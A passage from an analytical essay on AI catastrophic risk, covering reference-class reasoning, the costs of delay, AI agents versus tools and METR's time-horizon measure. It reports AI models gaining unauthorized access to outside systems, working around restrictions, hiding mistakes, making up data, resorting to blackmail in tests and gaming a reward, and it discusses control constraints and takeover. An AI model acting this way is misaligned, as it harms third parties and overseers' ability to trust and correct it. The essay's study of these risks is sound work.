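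Nielsen does not find the idea of grey goo absurd, noting that self-replicating things have transformed the planet at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. But the prediction that people would soon be able to build self-replicating machines that could do this was wrong. Skeptics could once say the same of predictions about AI, but that is harder to argue now. Christiano told Patel that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Grey goo is still a fair warning against trusting experts' timetables or assuming that a disaster will happen because a mechanism for it is conceivable.

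### How the choice of class can settle the answer

How worrying AI looks depends on whether it is compared with past technologies, where the worst rarely happened, or with the arrival of more capable newcomers, where it often did. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that European ships and weapons were a catastrophe for the peoples of the Americas and Australia, and that modern humans' superior technology probably helped to finish off the Neanderthals. Hinton similarly says that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

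The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI will have goals of its own and the ability to pursue them against people. Comparing AI to a car or to a rival species assumes an answer to that question. Someone who has already decided that the answer is no will naturally compare AI to a car, and can then cite the history of the car as if it were separate evidence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a related complaint in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). The "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class of many closely similar cases. Kokotajlo found people also using the term for deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias by intuition, or doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Research on forecasting supports the original method, and because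 the other methods share its name, people trust them too, without the same evidence. He recommended dropping the term and saying which method one is using.

By Kokotajlo's standard, an analogy is a reference class with a smaller sample and looser similarities. Both sides of this debate argue mostly by analogy, using examples such as bicycles and Neanderthals. Kokotajlo also quotes someone who argued that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AI rapidly overtake humans. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because reference classes work best where there is plenty of past experience.

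A commenter on the 2023 post argued the opposite, that people have no evidence to justify a narrow reference class for something that does not exist yet and so must use the broadest one. A broad class does have more cases, which makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate won't apply to AI if the cases are too unlike it.

Using several classes and stating the weight of each is more honest than choosing one. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary inventions carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and another class carries a 20 percent risk. Someone who is 70 percent confident that AI belongs in the first class and 30 percent confident that it belongs in the second would estimate the risk at 0.7 × 1 percent plus 0.3 × 20 percent, or 6.7 percent. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the class the person thinks is probably wrong. A low estimate therefore requires being very sure that AI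 is an ordinary invention, and the history of ordinary inventions cannot justify that confidence.

### Bostrom's urn and the reply from Human Progress

Zimet (2026) gives the fullest reply from Follett's own publication, in *The AI Debate*, a column in the Human Progress newsletter. He compares AI's critics with the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose characters uncover knowledge that people were better off without. But he calls the disasters that critics predict "real possibilities", and says the same of earlier fears that physicists would start a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth, that terrorists would use biological weapons, and that economic growth would exhaust the planet's resources. Most of these fears proved unfounded, he writes, though any of them might have come true. In his view, new knowledge always carries some chance of mass destruction, and the question is whether intelligence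 is worth the risk.

Zimet takes his picture of that risk from Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that nobody can put back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one by luck rather than care. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, which physicists in 1933 could not have ruled out. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

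Zimet counters with the physicist David Deutsch, who told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "every white ball you take out and have reduces the number of black balls". Knowledge protects people as well as endangering them. An Oxfordshire winter would kill an unclothed person within hours, and people could now learn to deflect an asteroid that would once have ended the human species. Zimet concludes that refusing new knowledge is more likely to lead to extinction, and that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity could probably also protect it from countless other threats.

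Deutsch's point matters a great deal in the long run. If every draw has a 1 percent chance of being black, the chance of drawing a black ball within 100 draws is about 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as the draws continue. If each white ball instead makes the next draw 5 percent safer, so that the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.95 percent and so on, the total risk never exceeds about 18 percent. But the very next draw carries a 1 percent risk in both cases. Deutsch's argument is therefore a good reason to keep inventing, but it is almost no help in judging whether a particular invention is safe.

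Deutsch conceded as much in the same answer, in a passage that Zimet leaves out. He said his claim was not a law of nature and the next ball could be the black one, although he considered every argument that it will be fallacious. He also accepted that the order of discovery matters. When the host asked about research that makes viruses more dangerous, Deutsch said it would be reasonable in principle to halt it until laboratories were secure enough, though he was very suspicious of any rule that made all of them stop. Christiano's request that AI companies fix their security before they improve their algorithms is similar, because it also concerns what to learn first.

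### A mistaken ban and a missed warning

A mistaken ban kills people by delaying a technology's benefits, even if a missed warning could end everything. Bostrom now stresses the harm of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary aging and disease, which advanced AI might cure. Counting only people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he often favors moving quickly to build the technology, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

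In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who fears an AI catastrophe, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than it may sound. He cautions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version he posted online, that he has set aside other important factors, including how the answer would change if the aim were to minimize the risk to humanity as a whole.

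Whether a delay would save lives on balance depends heavily on its length, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would save more living people than would die because of it if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of more than 0.07 points would be enough. If it would prevent all of them, a fifty-year ban would have to reduce the risk by more than 35 points. Counting future generations would lower all of these thresholds.

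Short pauses therefore seem to do little harm compared with the risks Christiano describes, if people use the time to reduce those risks. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks fixing the companies' security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Existing AI models could stay in use meanwhile, so a pause would do less harm than calculated. A pause that left the risk unchanged would still lead to deaths, without any benefit.

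The way a government enforces a ban may do more harm than the delay. Zimet quotes Yudkowsky's proposal that countries be willing to bomb a rogue data center, and that nuclear powers accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. Bostrom thinks that full protection against easily made weapons of mass destruction would require constant worldwide surveillance. He also describes milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines. If the fear of AI proved mistaken, a government could drop such a rule within a year or two, but it could not undo a nuclear war.

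## Whether AI agents differ from earlier tools

AI risk advocates say that AI agents differ from earlier tools such as the bicycle, which does nothing until someone rides it and goes where the rider steers. They argue that engineers train an agent instead of designing it line by line, and that the agent picks its own intermediate steps toward a goal, which may not be the goal its makers intended. They also argue that as agents become more capable, people find it harder to check their work or correct them.

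Companies today build AI agents by training them, and let them choose their own steps. The two sides disagree mainly about whether agents will develop unintended goals that matter, and whether people will lose the ability to correct them.

### Code that nobody wrote

Andreessen takes comfort in the idea that AI is code that people write and run. People do write the program that trains a model, but the model itself is a neural network, a huge set of numbers that start out random. The training program scores the network's outputs, adjusts the numbers to make better-scoring outputs more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Kokotajlo, who had recently quit OpenAI, described the result as "code that nobody wrote" on Undark's 2024 podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* He said that the finished network scores very well, but its makers do not know how. He guessed that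 researchers would need about ten more years to find out.

A network can score well without doing what its makers wanted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in a speech to a Berkeley conference, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In 2016, when Clark was at OpenAI, researchers there were training an agent to play a boat-racing video game for points. The boat circled endlessly through the same high-scoring target, hitting walls and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model whose training rewards something that only roughly matches being helpful.

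Anyone watching the boat could see its fault within a minute, but a fault in a model that writes thousands of lines of software is harder to spot. The example still shows how such faults differ from a snapped bicycle chain, which makes the bicycle worse at everything. The boat was very good at the wrong thing, and a more capable boat would have been even better at it.

Clark also answers the argument from past panics. He recalls being afraid of shapes in his bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people have turned on the light and found "true creatures". His evidence is that Anthropic's newest model at the time sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. He worries because nobody can fully explain or predict such behavior, whether or not the model is conscious.

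The word "creature" makes this evidence more dramatic but no stronger. Clark also assumes the point in dispute when he tells his audience that people who think the creature is unreal are "guaranteed to lose". His company sells these systems, so it may gain from their reputation for power. However, he also urged the public to force companies like his to publish data about whatever worries people, which is not an obvious way to promote their products.

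### Self-driving cars and general systems

Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur who tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, distinguishes AI agents from self-driving cars by the range of things they can do. Both act without a human operator, so autonomy alone cannot be what makes agents dangerous. In *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs*, an early 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, he says he wants self-driving cars sooner, as Follett does, because driving already kills many people and a safer driver is an improvement even if it sometimes causes harm. He says a self-driving car "can only do one thing" and will not surprise anyone by starting to do science. He considers a system that can do science and pursue any long-range goal "a whole different kind of animal".

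Labenz also wishes there were more nuclear power, and he agrees with perhaps 80 or 90 percent of Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which was written after the essay on AI. A general dislike of change does not easily explain his fear of advanced AI. He could still be wrong, but a warning from someone who welcomes most inventions is better evidence than one from someone who fears them all.

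His distinction also affects how regulators can assess safety. They can judge a self-driving car by its crashes per mile because it only drives. Nobody can list everything a general agent might do, so a good record on one kind of task is weaker evidence of how it will behave on another.

### What agents did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies reported a series of incidents involving real organizations. The most serious at Anthropic were four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. The models were also running without the safeguards included in the released versions.

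Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million understates how often this happens when a model has internet access, because in many of those transcripts the model had none and could not have done the same thing. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a more useful rate for one setting, a hacking exercise in which testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and switched off its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate does not apply to ordinary use.

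Milder cases came from other evaluations and Anthropic's daily work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude acting on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal.

OpenAI reported similar problems in September, when it published six cases from training and evaluation in which models tried to hide mistakes, made up data or acted without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). By mid-October the total had reached 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

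In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its most serious incidents partly on poor security. It also identified motivated reasoning in the models and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness resembles what Clark saw in the boat. The models pursued the task they had, and other people's systems were in the way. They do not appear to have had plans of their own against anyone. Advocates do not find this very reassuring, because the catastrophe they describe does not require malice either. Kokotajlo points out that humans have driven many species to extinction, nearly always as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

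People created the conditions for the worst cases by removing safeguards and connecting the models to the internet, as skeptics can point out, and better security would probably have prevented them. But a power saw without its guard injures only people who touch it, while these models tried to get into other systems. The skeptics' stronger point is that companies found the faults and began to fix them, as carmakers did. Anthropic's alignment researchers also report substantial progress on an earlier problem, in which models resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. Such repairs depend on people noticing faults in time, and it is a bad sign that OpenAI took months over its critical cases.

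### How long agents can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much agents can do by themselves, the 50 percent time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may itself take more or less than an hour on such a task.

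The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was as much as 27 hours by November 2026, measured on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks make an agent less like a bicycle, because one instruction leads to many choices that nobody reviews. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of doing something unauthorized at each step. The chance that it does so at least once is about 1 percent in a task of 10 steps and about 18 percent in a task of 200. If its tasks become twice as long, the chance at each step has to fall by about half to keep the risk per task the same. Whether agents are becoming safer therefore depends on whether their reliability at each step improves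 faster than their tasks lengthen, and the time horizon measures only the length of tasks.

The measure has other limits. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimates for long tasks are also rough, partly because researchers have often guessed how long people would need for the longest ones instead of timing them. Ajeya Cotra of METR noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that one model's estimate of about 12 hours had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

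Models also do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best models' designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the trend badly misrepresents ordinary work. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons he reconstructed from benchmark scores, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. His numbers imply that the models could reliably handle real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and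 9 minutes at Google.

If Naam is right, agents will take longer to replace researchers than the METR trend suggests, and people will have more time to prepare. His figures are less relevant to whether agents stay within their limits. The models in the 2026 incidents were no better at office work than the ones he describes, and they still accessed systems they should have left alone.

### Writing, print and markets

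Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents. In their view, an intelligent agent acts on a changing world, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. A large model, they say, summarizes and rearranges what people have already written, much as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. They think people mistake chatbots for agents because humans have always told stories through invented characters. They accept that a future AI could be an agent, but expect it to need a different design rather than just more data and computing power.

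This description fits a question-answering model better than an AI agent. Developers now connect models to software that lets the models repeatedly take an action, see the result and choose the next action. Such a system could pursue the wrong thing whether or not it has beliefs in the human sense, since the boat had none and still did so. Markets have no minds either, and they regularly produce outcomes that nobody chose, such as pollution.

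Farrell and colleagues' comparison also counts against the view that fears of technology are usually exaggerated. They say that writing, print, markets and bureaucracies all provoked "justified concerns", including about misinformation and the concentration of power. They blame the 2008 financial crisis partly on central banks that reduced the economy to a few numbers and so missed the trouble in housing. Societies limited such harms with libel laws, deposit insurance and securities regulators, all of which took sustained effort to establish. Anyone who cites the article against AI risk advocates should therefore also accept that AI probably needs new rules. But Farrell and colleagues think talk of superintelligent agents distracts people from the problems those rules should address.

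### Locks instead of trust

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in a debate with Kokotajlo on the Undark podcast that people have been predicting humanlike AI for 70 years and have always been wrong. In the 1950s the *New York Times* reported that computers would soon walk, talk and be conscious. This track record is better evidence than old fears of bicycles, because the predictions concern the same technology, and at least some of the same claims, as today's. But they were mostly predictions that powerful AI would come soon, so their failure is more a reason to doubt timetables than to think that AI would be safe once it came.

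Narayanan also argued that language models could not go far beyond their training data, and so could not adapt if someone changed how the rook moves in chess. That argument now looks wrong, because the hundreds of new mathematical results that Christiano described were not in any model's training data.

The two men differed most over artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI able to do every economically valuable task. Kokotajlo gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Narayanan gave it at most a 1 percent chance by 2029 or 2030, and found one in a million more believable than 50 percent. He thought many unlikely things would have to happen first. Kokotajlo expected AI that automates AI research to make the remaining advances much easier.

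Narayanan's very low figures depend on the obstacles being largely independent, and AI that speeds up its own development would make them less so. If five independent obstacles each have a 10 percent chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all five is one in 100,000. If the first still has a 10 percent chance, but overcoming it would raise the chance for each later one to 80 percent, the chance of overcoming all five is about 4 percent.

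Narayanan and Kokotajlo agreed more about safety. Narayanan pointed out that nobody can read other people's minds either, and that societies cope with dangerous people through measures such as door locks. He wanted to constrain AI from the outside instead of depending on alignment, the effort to make a system's goals match its makers' intentions. "If we're ever in a position where we're relying on alignment," he said, "then we've already lost." Kokotajlo liked this and wondered whether working at OpenAI had lowered his own standards. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later set out their wider view in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy while people keep control of it.

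The 2026 incidents support Narayanan's emphasis on outside constraints, since the worst of them happened after containment failed or AI systems were deliberately given internet access. They also show that leading companies did not always maintain those constraints, even when testing hacking ability. Constraints may also fail against AI systems that are cleverer than the people who design them. Narayanan answers that people should never give AI systems enough autonomy to become that dangerous, but this may be hard to enforce when companies profit from agents that need less supervision.

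### From a different kind of technology to a catastrophe

Showing that AI agents differ from bicycles removes one reason to expect AI to be safe, but it does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. To cause one, agents would also need harmful goals that survive attempts to correct them, enough ability to overcome human resistance, and a way past any constraints people had set up. Even then, the outcome could vary. Kokotajlo told Undark that he put the chance of some AI catastrophe at about 70 percent, but the chance of AI killing everyone at about 20 percent. He said AI systems in control of the world might have goals that were not so bad for people.

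METR has looked at how close current models are to meeting these conditions. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had detected. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

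Skeptics can fairly cite this review, by evaluators who take the danger seriously, as evidence that a catastrophe was not imminent in July. Advocates can point out that limited capability protects only temporarily when time horizons double every few months. Neither side should rely heavily on the review, which Jurkovic and colleagues called "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

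Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass. This uncertainty weakens confident reassurance and confident predictions of disaster equally.

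AI capabilities may also grow faster if AI does more of the work of improving AI, which Clark named as one of his main fears. METR examined that danger separately, with much more access to Anthropic's private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
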